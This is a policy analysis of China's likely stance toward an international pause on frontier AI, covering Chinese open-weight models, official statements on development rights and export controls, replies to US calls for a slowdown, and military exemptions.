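Developers abroad now build on Chinese models by default. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, 70 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face (models adapted from other models) were based on Chinese ones. Constellation Research cites Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for Meta's models. Even in the United States, most open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to Wallstreetcn, though its count includes versions that companies had only compressed or converted for their own chips.

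This kind of influence can disappear quickly. Meta's Llama models were the base for 44 per cent of new derivatives in August 2024 but only 11 per cent a year and a half later. Developers moved to Qwen because it was better and came in more sizes, and they could move again.

Chinese companies earn income from open-weight models indirectly, by selling computing time to run them, platforms for building agents, and help with fine-tuning. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud service to companies in South-East Asia and Africa. But customers can run Qwen on an American cloud without paying Alibaba. Some developers have started to guard against this. A few recent large releases came with tighter licences, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*.

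Export controls make publishing model weights more attractive to Chinese start-ups. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that these start-ups lack the chips to serve all their users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, foreign companies can run the model on their own chips, including Nvidia chips that China can't buy. The start-ups give up only revenue that they lacked the chips to earn, and the attention their models get helps them attract investors and staff.

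Chinese models also limit what American companies can charge. In the summer, Anthropic's Opus models cost $25 per million tokens written and its most expensive model cost $50, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Moonshot lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 68 yuan, or about $10. Many companies now send only their hardest tasks to expensive models and the rest to cheap ones, which are often Chinese. Chinese models are not always cheaper, since Anthropic's small Haiku model cost only $5. But every task that moves to a Chinese model takes away revenue that American companies need to pay for chips.

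### Diplomacy towards poorer countries

China has presented itself as a provider of AI to developing countries since at least 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and Beijing followed it with an action plan that promised training programmes, mainly for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). About a fifth as many countries signed the agreement as had co-sponsored the resolution, so many more governments wanted help with AI than were ready to join a Chinese-led body a year after it was proposed.

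Di, who wants the state to subsidise Chinese AI abroad, describes the open models as an invitation to "hitch a free ride with China". He compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, in which the Communists first gained strength in poorer areas.

Partner countries have taken up several Chinese systems. InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives two examples:

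- In Uganda, a non-profit organisation built a language model on Qwen that covers 68 African languages.
- Eight countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, use MAZU, a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. More than 50 had tried it online by October.

Richer countries use the models too. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages.

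Diplomacy seems to matter more for public services like MAZU than for language models, whose spread depends mostly on the weights being free and good. The Ugandan organisation needed no treaty or training programme to download Qwen, but a national weather service probably needs an agreement between governments before it relies on a foreign warning system.

### A training halt and a ban on releases

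A training halt and a ban on releasing weights would affect this strategy in nearly opposite ways. Suppose a health ministry in a developing country uses its own servers to run a version of Qwen fine-tuned for local languages.

| What the ministry needs | Under a training halt | Under a ban on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model it runs now | It keeps the model | It keeps the model, because nobody can recall the copies |
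| A better model next year | No new large model from either country | Available only as an online service, Chinese or American |
| Patient data kept at home | No change | It must send data to a foreign company to use a better model |
| Another local language | Possible, unless the halt covers fine-tuning | Possible, but only with the old weights |

The halt would make existing Chinese models more competitive. Suppose the ministry also pays by the token for harder work, and the models write 10 billion tokens a year for it. At the prices above, and not counting the tokens the models read, it would pay about $100,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $250,000 for an Opus model. The American model would have to be worth at least $150,000 a year more to the ministry. Each new American release might be worth that much without a halt, but during one, a model that was not worth the extra money at the start would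 become worth it only if its price fell. American companies could afford some price cuts, since they would save on training and have more chips free for customers.

A halt would also protect Qwen from being displaced as Llama was, because no competitor could release a better large model for developers to build on. Chinese laboratories would lose the publicity that comes with each release, but so would all other laboratories.

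A ceiling could be better still for China, because the first Chinese laboratory to reach it could publish the weights of a model as good as any that American companies were allowed to train. American companies would find it hard to charge $25 for something others could run at cost. They would have a strong commercial reason to ask that the deal ban open-weight releases, whatever they thought of the safety arguments.

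A ban on releasing model weights would end China's open-weight strategy. The ministry could still buy Chinese AI, but only as an online service, where Chinese companies would compete with American ones that have more chips. Local control and the freedom to adapt the model are what mainly distinguish the Chinese offer, and they would remain only in models already released, which would become outdated. Even if the ban bound both countries equally, it would affect China more, because the best American models are already closed.

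China's losses would depend on which models a publication ban covered. A ban on only the most capable models would still allow the small ones, which account for nearly all downloads. Schools and farms that use small models might hardly notice. But China would still lose the benefits of publishing large models, which put the most pressure on American prices and do the most for its reputation.

### Moonshot and Alibaba chose differently

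The two best-known Chinese releases of the autumn show how much the companies' interests differ. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It had first removed material on cyber attacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough chips could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

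Alibaba, by contrast, became less open. In August it released the weights of a top-range model, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the open version handled only text. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

Measured downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in the first seven months of 2026 were about 55 times Moonshot's, according to theCUBE Research. Qwen's range of sizes also attracts developers who may later pay for Alibaba's cloud or its closed flagship. A ban on open-weight releases of only the most capable models would affect Alibaba little, since it recently chose to keep its flagship closed. The same ban would stop most of the releases Moonshot is known for, because Moonshot publishes mainly very large models. If the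 ban also covered small models, Alibaba would lose the most.

### Signs that Beijing may restrict releases

Officials from China's commerce ministry and state planning agency met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in June and early July to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). Two of Potkin's sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

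A journal of the Supreme People's Court has published a more detailed idea. At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers:

1. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them.
2. More advanced technology would need a security review.
3. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only inside China.

Later that July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Between the two reports, Xi told the conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster warns against reading this as a decision in favour of open weights, because Xi's next point was about security and control. He thinks the danger of cyber attacks on China could lead to a clampdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, since the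 state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

Alibaba and Moonshot have both published large models since the July talks, so any restriction has not stopped releases at that level. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max fits the third tier of the jurists' proposal, but it also makes commercial sense.

If Beijing did adopt the third tier, it would lose much less from a treaty that banned such releases, because China would already have given them up. Beijing might even prefer a treaty, which would also stop American companies from taking over the market for large open models. Meta and Nvidia both released new open models in the summer.

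### Do open weights make a pause unenforceable?

A common objection to any pause is that governments cannot control a model once its weights are public. Anyone can copy the files, remove the safeguards and continue the training, so the next advance could come from a company or country that never agreed to the pause. Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for this concern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 given much more computing power in the late stages of training, mainly for reinforcement learning. Moonshot produced it about three months after announcing K3, without training a new model from scratch. Another company could do the same with the published weights.

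Weights are of little use without chips. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and improving one takes more. Inspectors can find large clusters of chips much more easily than files. Webster also has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so a government that could sign the agreement controls the supply of their new weights.

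The reply is most convincing for individuals and small groups, because a few million dollars wouldn't stop a large company or a government. Inspectors might also mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary inference. Published weights would therefore make a pause easier to break, especially as chips became cheaper each year. But the most dangerous violations would still need big data centres, which are few enough to watch. The reply also doesn't cover misuse of already public models, which would continue under any kind of pause.

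American negotiators could accept this reply and still want a release ban, because each new set of published weights would give potential violators a better starting point. The ban would then add to what China gives up under a halt or a ceiling. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to American models or chips for the countries that would lose free Chinese models.

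## Development rights, security and sanctions in Chinese statements

Chinese officials have not said publicly what they would want in return for joining a pause. But since at least 2021 they have argued that countries that cooperate on the dangers of a technology should have free access to its benefits. They have applied this argument to AI since 2023. They treat this access as a matter of development rights.

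### Development rights

In Chinese statements, "development rights" means the right of every state to develop its economy and technology without obstruction by others. The idea goes back to the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. The declaration gives the right to individuals and peoples, but Chinese officials more often claim it for states, especially developing countries, among which they count China.

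Applied to AI, a right to development would cover buying chips, working with foreign researchers and training one's own models. If China has a right to the chips, the United States owes it an end to the export controls, and Beijing shouldn't have to offer restraint in return. An American negotiator would see lifting the controls as a valuable concession. A right to development is also easier to reconcile with a ceiling on AI development than with a halt, which would stop China while it was still behind.

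Beijing says it will retaliate to protect its "sovereignty, security and development interests", a standard phrase in Chinese statements. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so translators have to choose between the two. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean protection against a model that escapes control, a foreign cyber attack or dependence on foreign chips.

### From the 2021 resolution to the 2025 action plan

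In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on the peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution concerns technology with both civilian and military uses. It supports efforts to stop the spread of weapons but objects to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes.

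The model comes from arms control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. A Chinese negotiator who applied this to AI would expect a country that accepted limits on dangerous systems to get easier access to chips and software. The nonbinding resolution came almost ten months before the first US controls on AI chips, though the US had already restricted sales to Huawei. China was therefore making the argument before anyone asked it to join a pause.

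Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip rule. The timing was probably a coincidence, because he spoke at a long-planned forum. The initiative supports testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping AI under human control. It also says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or political system, and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The text doesn't formally tie these provisions to the safety measures, but a government that accepted all of it would have to give up most of its export controls.

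At the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese delegation also protested against American restrictions. Two months later, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping poorer countries with AI. The resolution called only for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, and the United States supported it.

The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for risk assessments and the sharing of information about threats, and for fewer technological barriers and more computing infrastructure in poorer countries. Its language on restrictions is milder than the 2023 initiative's. Premier Li Qiang was more direct in his speech the same day. He listed a shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of skilled people among the obstacles to AI, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few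 countries and companies.

### Replies to the calls of September 2026

Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same weekend. The Chinese replies came from people of very different rank. Those from foreign ministry spokespeople matter most because they state the government's position.

Guo Jiakun gave the ministry's first reply on Monday. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest, and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development. Guo was responding both to the calls for a slowdown and to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead in AI. He did not say which of the two he considered fear-mongering, or whether AI development should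 slow down. Commentators accused the Americans of trying to preserve their technological supremacy, and some later reports wrongly attribute that accusation to the ministry.

On Tuesday a journalist asked Guo again about the slowdown and how China assesses the risks, and his answer was much milder. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said AI was developing at "incredible speed", which made it more important to calibrate regulation and strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from getting out of control. He said China gives equal weight to development and security and takes AI's risks seriously. He mentioned the third edition of the safety framework, released the day before, and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. Guo was turning down a plan written by one American company while accepting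 that the danger behind it was real.

In a statement on 9 September, a commerce ministry spokesperson answered American accusations that Chinese companies distil US models on an industrial scale (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry said something very similar in the 9 September statement, but the essay came out three days later, so the remark cannot have been a reply to Amodei. The Global Times article that Stan cites has the same order of events.

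The ministry's statement is still relevant to a pause because it addresses both AI safety and American restrictions. The spokesperson accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson also offered "constructive and professional" talks about AI risks, based on equality and mutual benefit, and noted that Xi and Trump had already agreed to hold a dialogue.

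State media and academics were harsher. The Global Times, which is often more combative than the ministries, published an editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper also interviewed researchers, who mostly attacked Amodei's motives:

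- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models.
- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company raises its valuation and its political importance when it describes its technology as dangerous.
- Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Qi that the call for a slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

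Few of the experts dismissed the danger itself. Liu said people should take the long-term risks seriously, and Zhou Mi, a trade researcher who also spoke to Qi, wanted more coordination between major economies. If these views are typical, American companies are badly placed to persuade Chinese experts, who expect them to exaggerate.

### Replies to the November chip rule

Both Chinese ministries responded on 17 November, the day after BIS released its rule on remote computing. Guo called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026) and said they went against the understandings the two sides had reached. The commerce ministry threatened retaliation but also asked the United States to return to "consultation and cooperation" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*,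 2026). In June, it had responded to another tightening of the chip controls without threatening retaliation (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

| What officials were answering | Their verdict | Threat of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls, 4 June | "Consistently opposed" | None |
| Distillation accusations, 9 September | "Groundless" | Countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese AI companies |
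| Calls for a slowdown, 14 and 15 September | Fear-mongering won't help; safeguards will | None |
| Remote-computing rule, 17 November | "Strongly dissatisfied", "firmly opposes" | Countermeasures if the US persists |
| Question about a global pause, 8 December | "Noted" the remarks | None |

Chinese ministries choose such phrases carefully, and they save the strongest ones for export controls. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the chip rule is a US government measure that is already hurting Chinese companies, while the pause is an idea from the heads of private companies. Officials would have had little reason to threaten retaliation against an essay, even if they disliked it as much as the chip rule.

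The threat in November was credible because China had an easy way to carry it out. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds back new technology restrictions and Beijing keeps critical minerals flowing. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November, so it could have restored the ban by letting the suspension expire. The bargain also shows that Beijing trades concessions for relief from technology restrictions, even though it claims a right to the technology.

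### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese scientists discussed the slowdown in more detail on 2 December, at a forum organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays in which each said his company had recently slowed its development. Ma Jihua had predicted in September that no company would do so. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

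Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, was the bluntest speaker. "Development is paramount," he said. He opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another", and would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or change their own goals. That exception could be large, because recursive self-improvement dominated the discussion and an AI that built its own successor might well count as having gone beyond its design.

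Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a problem for Gao's proposal, because regulators can confine restrictions to dangerous systems only if they can identify those systems beforehand. Otherwise, they must choose between a broader limit and waiting for an accident.

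These speakers are not China's leaders, despite Kanchwala's headline. Gao advises the government but doesn't speak for it. Xinhua, the state news agency, left Gao and the dispute over slowing down out of its report on the forum. It quoted university officials and Hong Kong's justice secretary on cooperation and legal frameworks. If the government had wanted Gao's words to serve as its answer to the Americans, Xinhua could have reported them.

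### A direct question about a global pause

In December the foreign ministry had to respond to a more specific idea. Amodei had said that he did not support a pause by American companies alone, but that "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", the world should do it. He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last, but that people should try, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry whether China would agree to such coordinated measures.

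The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no. According to Yicai's Chinese text of the answer, Mao said the ministry had noted the remarks, then repeated Guo's September phrases about calibrating regulation and preventing loss of control almost word for word. Mao added that China supported in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. The official line had barely changed in twelve weeks, although the proposal had changed from an American-led slowdown to a verified agreement with China as a party.

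Mao had little reason to say more. Trump rejects calls for a pause because he thinks it would help China, so the US government has made Beijing no offer. Saying yes would have conceded part of China's bargaining position to a private company, while saying no would have let Washington blame China for the race. Most foreign ministries would give an evasive answer in that situation, and it is little evidence of how China would respond to a formal US proposal.

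### What Beijing has agreed to

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Negotiators had prepared for this at trade talks a few days earlier, so the same officials were dealing with both AI safety and trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their exchanges at those talks as candid and constructive.

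*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' slightly different versions of the agreement. The American version, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange to take place by November. The Chinese version calls them an AI dialogue and puts the next exchange in November.

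Neither version limits what anyone may build. The American one doesn't say what counts as an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). At the trade talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. A channel limited to those might leave out a model that escaped a test environment without harming the other country, though both governments would learn most about the danger from that kind of event. Gong said at the Hong Kong forum that the two sides should agree on definitions and on which incidents they must report.

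The American side also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo and Mao want a global governance framework with the United Nations at its centre, so the two governments disagree about where any rules should come from. China prefers the United Nations partly because developing countries have a majority there and many of them share China's views on access to technology.

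Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi said the two countries should coordinate better against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Xi attached no condition about chips to this, but separately asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns, which would cover export controls. The disputes over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

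The follow-up has been weak. The chief trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, don't seem to have met about AI in Shenzhen, and by early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was working. It is also unclear which side caused the delay.

### Three readings of the Chinese position

No Chinese ministry has ruled out a pause negotiated by the Chinese and US governments, but other evidence suggests that China has decided to refuse a pause. The analyst Lian Jye Su told The News International that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause, though he was talking about one shaped by American firms. Gao's remarks and the Global Times editorial also suggest refusal, as does the doctrine of development rights, because a government that considers AI development a right will not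 readily suspend it.

Another possibility is that Beijing is making an opening bid for relief from sanctions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing sees an "obvious question" in the American position: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing power, what does that cooperation look like? The texts since 2021 have made a similar point, and the minerals bargain shows that China is willing to trade. However, Beijing has not said what relief it would want in return for cooperating, and it agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel without getting the controls lifted. It has also discouraged its companies from buying some American chips, so it might not value relief highly unless that relief covered chipmaking machines.

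Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent stance. He thinks it may well change as Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Evidence from Chinese models matters because Chinese experts have readily dismissed American warnings as marketing. Guo's second reply and the successive editions of the safety framework suggest that officials are already paying attention, and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion has brought the most extreme danger to the Party's attention.

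Singer's argument is weakest where it moves from fear to a pause, because frightened officials could instead tighten domestic rules or continue development. Evidence of danger would strengthen the case for a pause most if it showed that domestic measures were not enough, for example because an American system had caused the harm or because the faults appeared in every large model, whoever trained it.

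The last two readings can both be right. In the earlier sum, the cost to China of joining a pause is (N − P) + D − S, where S is the value of the reduction in shared danger. If R is the value to China of any relief from sanctions that comes with the deal, China gains by joining when

**R > (N − P) + D − S**

Suppose the lost position and the domestic losses together come to 10, and the reduction in danger is worth 3. Relief from US export controls would then have to be worth more than 7. If an accident raised the value of reducing the danger to 8, relief worth a little more than 2 would be enough. Fear of AI would therefore reduce the relief China needs, though not necessarily to zero. A settled refusal would mean that Chinese leaders think the losses are too great for any realistic combination of relief and reduced danger to cover.

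### Evidence that would tell them apart

More of the usual statements won't help much in choosing between the three readings, since officials could make them under any of the three. Beijing's response to particular events would be more informative.

| Event | Settled refusal | Bid for sanctions relief | Waiting for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers to ease controls in return for a limit on training | Beijing accepts talks on controls but avoids the limit | It bargains over how strict the limit is | It still wants proof of the danger |
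| Washington tightens controls again | Its answer on a pause stays the same | It holds back AI safety talks until the US relents | It keeps the safety talks going |
| A Chinese model causes a serious accident | It adds rules at home only | It adds rules at home and asks for the same relief as before | It seeks shared limits even if the controls stay |
| Washington formally proposes a verified pause | It refuses | It replies with demands about chips and machines | It asks for technical talks on risks and inspection |

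The November chip rule was a partial test of the second row. Three days after BIS released it, Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety, which suggests that Beijing was not making safety talks conditional on chip policy. If the dialogue has stalled because China withdrew its negotiators in protest, that would suggest the opposite. Chinese and American officials know why no meeting took place in November, and a credible account of the reason would be more useful than another round of press briefings.

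The choice of negotiators would be another clue. If He Lifeng's trade team keeps control of the AI dialogue, it can easily trade safety off against tariffs, minerals and chips. If Beijing sends the officials who wrote the safety framework, or scientists who have tested Chinese models for loss of control, it probably wants to learn about the danger. The AI law that China is drafting would provide a third kind of evidence. If the law limited how capable a model could become before it passed certain tests, Beijing would be accepting a real constraint without any American concession, and it would be hard to believe that its refusal was settled.

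For now, the official texts give the least support to the view that China has firmly decided to refuse a pause. They don't show whether sanctions relief or evidence of danger would do more to bring China to an agreement, because since September the United States has offered no relief in exchange for a pause, and no Chinese model is known to have caused a disaster.

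## Military exemptions and the suspicion of secret American work

A military exemption would leave military or classified AI work outside a pause. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a pause, so the exemption is hypothetical, but governments often exempt military work from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

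States have several reasons to ask for an exemption. A country that limited its military AI would worry about rivals that had not signed, such as Russia. It would also have to let foreigners check some of its most secret computers. And much military AI has little to do with the dangers that a pause addresses. Software that steers a drone, for example, will not develop more advanced AI.

An exemption could cover a purpose (such as missile defence), a set of places (such as classified data centres), or a fixed amount of computing power. Purpose is the hardest to check, because civilian and military models use the same chips and much of the same code.

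### The follower's argument

A Chinese opponent of an exemption could argue as follows:

1. The United States has far more computing power than China, and some of it is in places that outsiders can't enter.
2. Military and civilian models come out of the same kind of training.
3. American laboratories could therefore go on training frontier models under a military label.
4. China could use the same clause, but with fewer chips it would get much less from it.
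5. A pause with an exemption would therefore stop China while the United States continued.

The United States has more chips than China, and its classified computing is growing. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and other government cloud regions. That could power about 930,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Together they would have slightly more computing power than Huawei's whole output in 2026. Much of this capacity will go to ordinary government work. Outsiders know roughly how much there will be from Amazon's press release, but they don't know what it will run.

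Military and civilian training overlap most for large language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Earlier that year OpenAI had installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In both cases the government was adapting commercial models, so a better commercial model would also improve intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Drone models, by contrast, have to fit on a small chip in the aircraft, and training them takes a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier model needs.

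The Pentagon's newest plan is mostly about drones. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). According to a memo of 30 November, the command should start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo adds that if it doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

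This is better evidence that Washington won't give up military AI than that it is preparing a secret AI programme, though a planner in Beijing could easily read it the second way. A pause covering only large training runs would not affect most drone software, so the new command would hardly need an exemption. If American negotiators still insisted on exempting large military training runs, China would have much more reason for suspicion.

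It is less certain whether American laboratories would continue under a military label. The 2025 contracts total at most $800 million, about a thousandth of US data-centre investment in 2026, which is far too little to pay for a hidden frontier programme. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI agreed within days to supply models for classified networks, so one company's refusal would not stop a determined government.

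Some Americans have openly called for a state programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and in his order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Both the recommendation and the mission are public, but a Chinese reader would notice the comparison to a project that built the atomic bomb in secret.

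China might soon discover a secret American programme. The programme would need hundreds of the researchers who now work at private laboratories, and their disappearance from public work would attract attention. *America's Superintelligence Project* also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. The paper is arguing for tighter security, so the claim may be exaggerated. But if it is even partly right, Beijing has a better view of secret American training than the United States has of secret Chinese training.

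The argument is therefore convincing against an exemption that allows unlimited large training runs, but weak if the exemption covers only small models or the use of existing ones.

### American suspicion of China

Americans have the same worry about China. Military–civil fusion is a Chinese national strategy for sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian companies and the armed forces. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. American officials conclude that any Chinese laboratory might be training models for the military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for helping China's military modernisation, and the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent called the listing a mistake.

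The strategy doesn't prove that a particular company trains military models, and American companies also work for their armed forces. The stronger reason for suspicion is that a secret would be easier to keep in China. A Chinese employee who reported a violation would risk prison, while an American could go to a newspaper or to Congress, as AI researchers have done over lesser matters.

China also has places to hide such work. Its idle data centres could run a secret job without turning customers away, but few of them have good chips. A secret run would more likely use a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips that appears in no official record.

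China mainly has to fear how much computing power the United States could use under an exemption, which a cap on exempt computing would address. The main risk for the United States is that it would not find out what China was doing, and only inspection could address that.

### What the two militaries have accepted

Existing commitments are about how the armed forces use AI. None limits what they may train.

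In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it required little change because neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also included no way to verify compliance.

Xi and Trump went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,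 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Much depends on what "major" and "launched" mean. A general could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose thousands of targets during the day. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, mentions investigative reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work, a human would be involved in each decision, but only for 72 seconds, which may not be long enough to notice a mistake.

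That same week, governments were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The United States was among the opponents. Like Russia and Israel, it argued that existing humanitarian law is enough (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

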